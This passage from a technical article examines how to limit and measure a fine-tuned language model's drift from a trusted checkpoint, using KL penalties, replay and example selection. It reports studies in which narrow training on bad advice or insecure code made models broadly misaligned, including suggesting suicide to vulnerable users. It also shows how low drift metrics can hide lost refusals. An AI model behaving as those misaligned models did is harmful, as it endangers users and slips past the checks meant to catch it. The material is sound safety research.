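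Kaczér and colleagues compared a method based on a trait's direction with one based only on the size of the shift. The first added the "evil" vector to the activations during training, which reduced the pressure on the weights to move in that direction. It cut general misalignment after training on bad medical advice from 19.75% to 0.17%. The second penalized the squared distance between old and new activations, and misalignment was 20.21%. The penalty may have restrained the model very little at the strength they used, so this result doesn't show that only direction matters. The penalty also barely changed the rate of bad advice in the training field (51.3% against 51.7%), and the model learned new arithmetic as well as it did with ordinary SFT.

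The main limitation of persona vectors is that someone has to name the trait first. A model that has become careless or deceptive may not have moved along the "evil" vector. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more false statements, while strengthening a feature connected with sarcasm did lead to falsehoods. They also tried a broader search, ranking 2.1 million features only by how much their activity rose on the training data, without using the misalignment test. The toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. A person could read through a hundred features, but would still need experiments to determine which of them cause bad conduct.

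### Closeness to a trusted checkpoint as a safeguard

The main reason to keep a model close to its starting checkpoint is that the checkpoint has already passed tests. Developers may have spent months looking for dangerous behaviour in an instruction-tuned model, and a team that fine-tunes it on support tickets can't repeat that work. If the outputs have barely changed on a wide range of prompts, most of the earlier results should still hold. Staying close to the checkpoint also helps prevent faults that nobody has thought to test for. The KL penalties in the experiments above prevented most of the misalignment, even though they contained no definition of it.

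The protection is only as good as the reference prompts. In the example above, the mean KL at the first token is 0.008 over 10,000 prompts, so the bound by Jung and colleagues allows the probability of bad outputs to rise by up to 6.3 percentage points on average. If the model goes from almost always refusing ten of those requests to almost always complying, the average rises by only 0.1 points, so it can lose those refusals and remain well within the bound.

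Long tasks weaken the protection further. An agent might write 20,000 tokens on one task. At 0.001 nats per token, that adds up to 20 nats, ten times the level at which the bound stops ruling anything out. Each step can look much like what the starting checkpoint would have written, even when the work as a whole is very different from what that checkpoint would have produced.

A model that drifts little also keeps its starting checkpoint's faults. Wang and colleagues' version of GPT-4o with no safety training scored 7% on their misalignment test before they trained it on any bad data, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users. A fine-tuned version with very low drift would keep doing so. They also took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned.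 That recovery is drift from the misaligned checkpoint, and a strict enough limit on drift would have prevented it. *SAVeR$^2$* treats a large KL on safety prompts as a sign of success, because there the drift came from aligning the model.

A KL penalty can block harmless learning for the same reason. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Ordinary SFT scored 30% to 38% on the three levels with swapped symbols, while the model trained with the KL penalty scored 1% or less on each. But on questions in Faroese, a language the model could hardly use before, the penalised model did slightly better than ordinary SFT (44.6% against 41.6%). The penalty may do most harm when a task contradicts what the starting checkpoint does confidently.

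The value of low drift as evidence of alignment depends on the starting checkpoint. If a well-tested model is fine-tuned on a narrow task, low drift on safety prompts and unrelated prompts is real evidence that it has kept its alignment. If the checkpoint has known faults, the prompts that expose them belong in a separate set. A high KL on that set may mean that fine-tuning is correcting the faults, but confirming this requires checking the model's answers.

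## Setting a limit on drift and keeping to it

A drift limit is a value of a drift measure that a team fixes before training. If a run exceeds the limit, the team stops it, changes it or examines it more closely. A limit can be derived mathematically, but it is far too strict for ordinary use, so the limit has to come from experiments.

### What a KL value guarantees

Suppose a grader gives every response a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $a$ be the starting checkpoint's average score on a prompt and $b$ the fine-tuned model's. Now imagine flipping a coin for each response, with a chance of heads equal to the response's score. The overall chance of heads is $a$ for the starting checkpoint and $b$ for the fine-tuned model. Recording only heads or tails can hide differences between the models but not create them. The KL between the two coins is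 therefore at most $D$, the forward KL over whole responses:

$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \le D$$

The left side is never smaller than $2(a-b)^2$. Both are zero when $b = a$. As $b$ changes, the left side changes at the rate $\frac{b-a}{b(1-b)}$, and $2(a-b)^2$ changes at the rate $4(b-a)$. Since $b(1-b)$ is never more than 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast in both directions. This is Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes, and it gives

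$$|a-b| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

The same limit holds for averages over many prompts. The bounds on forgetting and on bad responses in earlier sections rest on this inequality.

A KL of 0.02 nats per response allows the average score to change by up to 10 percentage points. If the KL is instead 0.02 nats per token and responses have 200 tokens, the total is 4 nats per response. The bound is then 141 percentage points, which is uninformative because the score can't change by more than 100.

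Using the first inequality directly gives a slightly tighter bound. A model that started at 90% could fall to about 83% in the first case and to 0.8% in the second, so the bound in the second case guarantees almost nothing even without the approximation in Pinsker's inequality.

Guaranteeing a change of at most 5 percentage points requires a KL of $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats per response, or 0.000025 nats per token over 200 tokens. llama.cpp's developers measured the same per-token KL between two 16-bit versions of Llama 3 8B. An SFT run that stayed within this limit would hardly teach the model anything.

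The bound is so strict because it allows for the worst case, in which all of the drift turns right answers into wrong ones. Most drift in a real run probably changes wording and format. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B differed from the original by 0.031 nats per token, or about 6 nats over 200 tokens, yet people routinely use 4-bit copies.

### Finding a usable limit

A team can set a drift limit by running several short pilots to see how much drift is acceptable for its model. The pilots should use the same starting checkpoint, training method and comparison texts as the real run, but different learning rates. For each pilot, the team measures the KL on prior-task prompts, the scores it wants to preserve and the score on the new task. It decides in advance how large a drop in the preserved scores it will accept.

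The following figures are invented to show the procedure. The starting checkpoint scores 81 on instruction following, and the team will accept a loss of 4 points.

| Learning rate | KL per token (nats) | Instruction following | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.004 | 81 | 52 |
| 0.000002 | 0.009 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.000004 | 0.018 | 78 | 66 |
| 0.000008 | 0.041 | 73 | 69 |
| 0.000016 | 0.095 | 64 | 70 |

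A plot of the instruction-following score against KL puts the acceptable limit between 0.018 and 0.041. The team could choose 0.018, or run another pilot with a KL between those two values. Doubling the learning rate from 0.000004 adds 3 points on the new task (last column) and loses 5 on the old one, so a strict limit sacrifices little new-task performance here.

With only 500 test prompts, sampling error could account for a difference of 2 or 3 points, so a real calibration needs several benchmarks and preferably more than one run at learning rates near the limit. Safety prompts need a separate limit, based on drift in the first few tokens or at the point where the response becomes either a refusal or an answer.

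The next step is to fine-tune on a dataset that wasn't used in the calibration, stop when the KL reaches the limit, and test the model. If it has lost more than 4 points, the limit doesn't work for that dataset, and the team needs a lower limit or a separate calibration for each kind of data. This check could well fail. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' results, the relation between KL and forgetting differed between synthetic news (KUP) and biomedical documents (BioASQ), though their samples were too small to be conclusive.

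Once the team has calibrated the limit, a program can check the model's drift against it every few hundred steps, which takes much less compute than running the benchmarks each time.

### A KL penalty and a better learning rate

The obvious way to keep drift down is to add a KL penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Padmanabhan and colleagues tried this with $\beta = 0.1$, which they considered fairly strong. They first chose the learning rate at which each model learned the most new facts, then trained at that rate with and without the penalty. Later they tried ten learning rates for ordinary SFT and kept the model that had learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points on each of IFEval (instruction following), MATH-Hard and HumanEval (programming). The table shows results for two models after training on KUP.

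| Model and training | IFEval | MATH-Hard | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct**, before | 80.7 | 49.9 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 65.8 | 24.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 69.8 | 27.6 | 40.1 |
| SFT, learning rate chosen to limit losses | 76.7 | 45.2 | 36.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct**, before | 85.3 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 68.1 | 14.7 | 35.1 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 64.9 | 16.1 | 33.7 |
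| SFT, learning rate chosen to limit losses | 82.0 | 20.5 | 33.9 |

The penalty saved only 4 of the 15 points that Qwen otherwise lost on IFEval, and Llama did worse with it than without it. Changing the learning rate worked much better. Llama learned as many new facts as with the penalty and scored 17 points higher on IFEval. Qwen kept far more of its mathematical ability but scored about 4 points lower on the new facts.

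The penalty did somewhat better in the other two models. With it, Qwen2.5-3B kept most of its old scores but learned less, and retuning the learning rate had much the same effect. Qwen3-8B did better with the retuned rate than with the penalty, both on all three old benchmarks and on the new facts. On BioASQ, the penalty improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores on all three old benchmarks without reducing learning, but it made Llama worse on all three.

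The comparison is biased towards the retuned learning rate because Padmanabhan and colleagues tried ten rates but only one penalty weight, and they selected the retuned models using some of the same benchmark scores they report. A lower learning rate combined with a penalty might have beaten either alone. Still, a lower learning rate is worth trying before a penalty because it needs no extra code and no second model.

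### Replay with a weak penalty

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) got far better results from a penalty in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They also tested replay, which mixes old training data into the new. Developers of open models rarely publish their training data, so the team used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in place of the original pretraining text.

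They used LoRA to fine-tune four Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The five tasks, which included simplifying text and writing headlines, had 1,000 training examples each. They measured forgetting as the average loss on six general benchmarks, and learning as the gain in similarity between the model's responses and the reference responses. The models' similarity scores started at about 81. Each figure below averages the four models, with seven runs for every task and setting.

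| Replay examples per training example | Penalty weight | Forgetting (points) | Learning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

(The paper prints an average of 2.7 for learning with three replay examples and no penalty, but the figures for its four models average about 2.5.)

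Combining three replay examples per training example with a weak penalty (weight 0.001) cut forgetting by a factor of 7.7, with no loss of learning. Replay alone cut forgetting by a factor of 3.3, and the penalty alone by 1.8. If the two effects simply multiplied, the combined factor would be about 6, so the combination worked at least as well as their separate effects would suggest.

Replaying three examples for every training example roughly quadruples the compute needed for the run, while replaying one doubles it and gives most of the benefit. Replaying seven worked no better than replaying three. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that the model had generated itself, but had trouble making it varied enough to help.

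The losses without replay or a penalty are surprisingly large for 1,000 examples. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points on average, which left it slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning. Riemer and colleagues conclude that larger models forget more in this kind of training. However, they chose one learning rate from preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the larger ones. They did not test how much forgetting a lower learning rate would have prevented, so the sevenfold improvement may come partly from comparing against a poor baseline.

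### Why the penalty worked in one study and not the other

One possible explanation is that the penalties covered different texts. Riemer and colleagues define theirs on the fine-tuning examples, and it reduced forgetting even without replay, so a penalty doesn't have to cover old tasks to protect them. It isn't clear whether the penalty also applied to the replayed web text in the combined runs. Padmanabhan and colleagues don't state which texts they applied theirs to, but it was probably the training documents. If so, both teams penalised drift on the new data, but on different kinds of data. A penalty on responses to instructions limits changes in how the model answers users, while one on news passages limits changes in how it continues a news story, which has much less to do with following a user's instructions or solving equations.

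The earlier results on misalignment fit this explanation, since there too the penalty's effect depended on which texts carried it.

Another explanation is that the tasks required different amounts of change. The facts in KUP contradict what the models learned earlier, so learning them means making some unlikely tokens likely, and a penalty on those tokens works directly against the training. The Qwen models could already simplify text and write headlines fairly well. BioASQ is a partial test of this explanation, because all four models already answered 68% to 79% of its questions correctly and so had less to learn. The penalty's results there were still mixed, so the amount of new material can't be the whole explanation.

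LoRA alone doesn't explain the difference either, and the learning rate is a more likely cause. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B using LoRA without a penalty. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' study, the model still scored 75.9 on IFEval, much higher than after full fine-tuning, but in Riemer and colleagues' study it lost 17.1 points on average. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, which for this model was a tenth of the rate Riemer and colleagues used.

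The penalty weights may also have meant different things. A weight of 0.1 hardly reduced learning in one study and almost stopped it in the other. For a forward KL penalty on the training texts, we can work out what a given weight should do. At one position, let $q$ be the distribution of next tokens in the training data. Up to a constant, the loss and penalty together are

$$-\sum_v \big(q(v) + \beta\,\pi_0(v)\big)\log\pi(v)$$

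which is smallest when

$$\pi = \frac{q + \beta\,\pi_0}{1+\beta}$$

With a weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model's predictions are therefore a mixture of 91% the training data's distribution and 9% the starting checkpoint's. Suppose the training data always have the same token at some position, and the starting checkpoint gave that token a probability of 1%. The trained model would give it 91%, and the forward KL at that position would be 2.3 nats. A weight of 1 would reduce the KL to 0.65 nats, and a weight of 10 would reduce it to 0.07. So a weight of 0.1 limits drift much less than one might expect once training has run long enough to reach this balance.

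Riemer and colleagues penalised the reverse KL. In the same example, a weight of 0.1 would let the token's probability rise even further, to 99.6%, so it is hard to see why such a penalty would nearly stop a model from learning. Perhaps their program summed the KL over each response but averaged the SFT loss over tokens, which would make the penalty many times stronger than its weight suggests. The paper doesn't show whether it did.

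Neither paper reports the KL that each penalised model reached, which is the most important missing figure because it would distinguish two kinds of failure. Llama may have drifted almost as far with the penalty as without it, which would mean the penalty was too weak. Or it may have drifted much less and still lost its abilities, which would mean that limiting KL on those texts doesn't protect those abilities. An experiment could separate most of these explanations by applying the same penalty to training documents, then chat responses, then prior-task prompts, and reporting the KL on all three.

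To keep drift within a limit, a program can measure the KL at intervals and adjust the penalty weight $\beta$, raising it when the KL is too high and lowering it when the KL is well below the limit. This adjustment is needed because the weight alone doesn't set a limit on drift.

### Training on text closer to the model's own

Developers can replace text the model is unlikely to produce, instead of restraining the model while it learns from that text. The oracle-label test showed that labels chosen to stay close to the starting network can reduce forgetting even though the loss is unchanged. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models and found that the training responses need not come from the latest version of the model. Generating a new set at the start of each pass through the data can reduce forgetting and takes less compute than sampling continually,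 as reinforcement learning does.

This works when the model can already produce some correct responses. It can't produce a fact it has never seen, so the developers have to supply it. Padmanabhan and colleagues do this with a method called DiSC. A frozen copy of the starting checkpoint reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training has to match those predictions without seeing the beginning, so it has to absorb the information there. For each token, the training target is the starting checkpoint's whole distribution, given the beginning of the document, instead of the single token that appears in the document.

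Under the same 5-point rule, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 44.2% of the questions on new facts after training with DiSC, compared with 36.3% after ordinary SFT, and kept similar scores on IFEval and MATH-Hard. Llama 3.1 8B answered 44.9% correctly with DiSC and 33.9% with ordinary SFT, but with DiSC it lost about 3 points more on IFEval and 5 more on HumanEval.

*MIXSD* (2026) introduces a related method that still uses the ordinary SFT loss. The starting checkpoint generates each training response token by token, with the correct answer in its prompt for most tokens and without it for a random share $\lambda$. The responses usually contain the new fact, but in wording much closer to the model's own.

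If a model learned the mixed text perfectly, its distribution at each position would be $(1-\lambda)$ parts the informed checkpoint and $\lambda$ parts the uninformed one. The ideal model under a forward KL penalty has the same form, with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. A share of $\lambda = 0.5$ therefore corresponds to a penalty weight of 1, ten times the one Padmanabhan and colleagues used. It also limits the forward KL at each position of the mixed text to $-\ln\lambda$, or 0.69 nats. Mixing changes the wording of the examples, while a penalty on a fixed dataset does not, which may be why mixing can be this strong without preventing the model from learning.

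The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on invented facts about fictional people and places. The table gives the average score on five general benchmarks, with the share of training facts the model could recall in brackets.

| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | Informed tokens only ($\lambda = 0$) | Mixed ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5 (0%) | 14.3 (99%) | 8.6 (96%) | 40.3 (97%) |
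| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 82.6 (0%) | 43.2 (100%) | 76.4 (99%) | 77.5 (89%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 (0%) | 46.1 (100%) | 66.7 (100%) | 72.4 (97%) |

Letting the model write the facts in its own words alone prevented much of the forgetting in the two larger models. In the smallest model it made the forgetting worse, and only the mixing helped. Qwen3-8B's scores fell by 1.6 points on general knowledge and 3.1 points on programming, but its average doesn't show these losses because its mathematics scores rose.

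Under ordinary SFT, the starting checkpoint assigned a probability below about 1 in 3,000 to between 27% and 42% of the tokens in the factual training responses. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the share was 4% to 8%. Training on such unlikely text could cause strange errors. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, half of the smallest model's wrong answers on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, named fictional entities from the training data. Nearly all the others were short template answers without any reasoning.

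These are unusually hard conditions for SFT, since a fictional name is bound to be unlikely, and a model trained on more varied responses would probably forget less. The best share also depends on the task. When Qwen3-8B learned invented arithmetic operations, its accuracy on new examples was 52.0% with $\lambda = 0.5$, 89.1% with $\lambda = 0.3$ and 86.9% with SFT. With $\lambda = 0.3$, it also kept more of its general abilities than with SFT.

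A limit on weight distance would not have picked out the better models. Across about 40 checkpoints of each model size, *MIXSD* reports correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 between squared weight distance and forgetting. Forgetting correlated more strongly, at 0.56 to 0.82, with a diagonal Fisher approximation of how far the update pointed in directions to which the outputs were sensitive.

### Mixing in pretraining text

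Replay needs much less data if the aim is only to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that including as little as 1% pretraining text in the fine-tuning mixture could prevent a model from forgetting its pretraining data.

Riemer and colleagues' models still lost about 5 points when half the examples were web text, but the two studies measured different kinds of forgetting. Bethune and colleagues measured loss on pretraining text, the same kind of text they mixed in. Riemer and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on benchmarks that included following instructions and writing programs, and ordinary web pages contain few examples of an assistant doing either. A team that wants to preserve chat behaviour should probably replay chat responses as well, such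 as the starting checkpoint's own responses to a wide range of prompts.

### Choosing examples under a drift budget

When a team has more training examples than it needs, it can choose the ones that disturb the model least. This is the purpose of SAFE-DRIFT, the method by Jung and colleagues that measures drift on a reference set of prompts. It begins by looking for the weight update that most improves the target skill within a drift budget $\rho$:

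$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^\top\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho,\quad \|\Delta\theta\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target skill and $F$ is the Fisher information on the reference prompts. When both limits apply, the best update points along $-(F+\alpha I)^{-1}g$, where $\alpha$ depends on the budget. The method selects the training examples whose combined gradients come closest to producing that update.

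For example, suppose the model has two weights, with curvatures of 25 and 1 on the reference prompts, and raising either one improves the target skill equally. An update of length 0.1 split evenly between them causes a drift of 0.065 nats. With $\alpha = 1$ and the same update length, the formula puts almost all of the change into the second weight. Drift falls by 91%, to 0.0057 nats, while the estimated improvement in the target skill falls by only 24%.

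The benefits were smaller on real models. Jung and colleagues tested SAFE-DRIFT on OLMo 2 7B in four settings, with three runs each. In the medical setting, it raised accuracy on the target questions by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 for the other ways of choosing examples, and the TruthfulQA score fell by 3.8 points instead of 6.2 to 8.3. SAFE-DRIFT therefore reduced both learning and damage, as a lower learning rate might also have done. In the programming setting, the model's stereotype score moved least with SAFE-DRIFT (0.15 points, against 0.54 to 1.16), but the standard deviation between runs was 0.66, so the difference could be chance. Choosing examples at random gave the largest gain in programming.

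When the programming test was repeated on five models, training on the 15% of examples that SAFE-DRIFT chose led to 31% to 60% less KL than training on all of them. Much of that reduction could come from training on less data, however the examples were chosen. SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest measured KL of the methods compared in only two of the five models.

The budget helps control drift. When Jung and colleagues varied it, the method's predicted drift had a rank correlation with the measured KL of 0.97 in the medical setting and 0.67 in an emotional support setting. But the budget is a looser limit than its name suggests. The calculation covers one small step, and they acknowledge that neither the selected examples nor a full training run has to stay within the budget. In the medical setting they set $\rho = 1$, at which Pinsker's bound would allow the probability of a bad response to rise by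 71 percentage points. They choose the budget by measuring drift on separate validation prompts, so it needs calibration just as a KL limit does.

On the programming task, SAFE-DRIFT also learned more and drifted less than methods that added 10% or 20% of replayed reference data. Adding a KL penalty on the reference data to two other selection methods reduced their drift. It also generally lowered their accuracy on the target task, even though this penalty, unlike the one in the KUP experiments, covered the prompts that the researchers wanted to protect.

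### A penalised measure is no longer an independent check

When training penalises KL, a low KL on the penalised texts shows mainly that the optimisation worked. The model may have learned to behave like its starting checkpoint on those texts while drifting on others, just as a model with a low training loss may do poorly on new examples. Trying many settings and keeping the one with the lowest KL has a similar but weaker effect, even without a penalty.

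The team should therefore keep some prompts out of the penalty and use them only for measurement. Held-out prompts of the same kind as the penalised ones will show whether the model has merely memorised its old behaviour on the penalised prompts. Prompts of other kinds will show whether the penalty also limits drift there, which matters more if users will send requests that the penalty never covered.

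It also helps to measure KL in the direction that isn't penalised. For example, if the penalty is on reverse KL, forward KL on the starting checkpoint's own responses can reveal lost behaviour that barely raised the penalty. The penalty also changes which kinds of drift remain, so a limit calibrated on unpenalised pilots may no longer correspond to the same loss of ability. Any team that adds a penalty should repeat the pilots with it switched on.

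Benchmarks can lose their independence in the same way. If a team uses IFEval to choose its learning rate, penalty weight and final checkpoint, the winning score will tend to be a little too high because it partly reflects luck. The final test should use prompts and benchmarks that had no influence on those choices.
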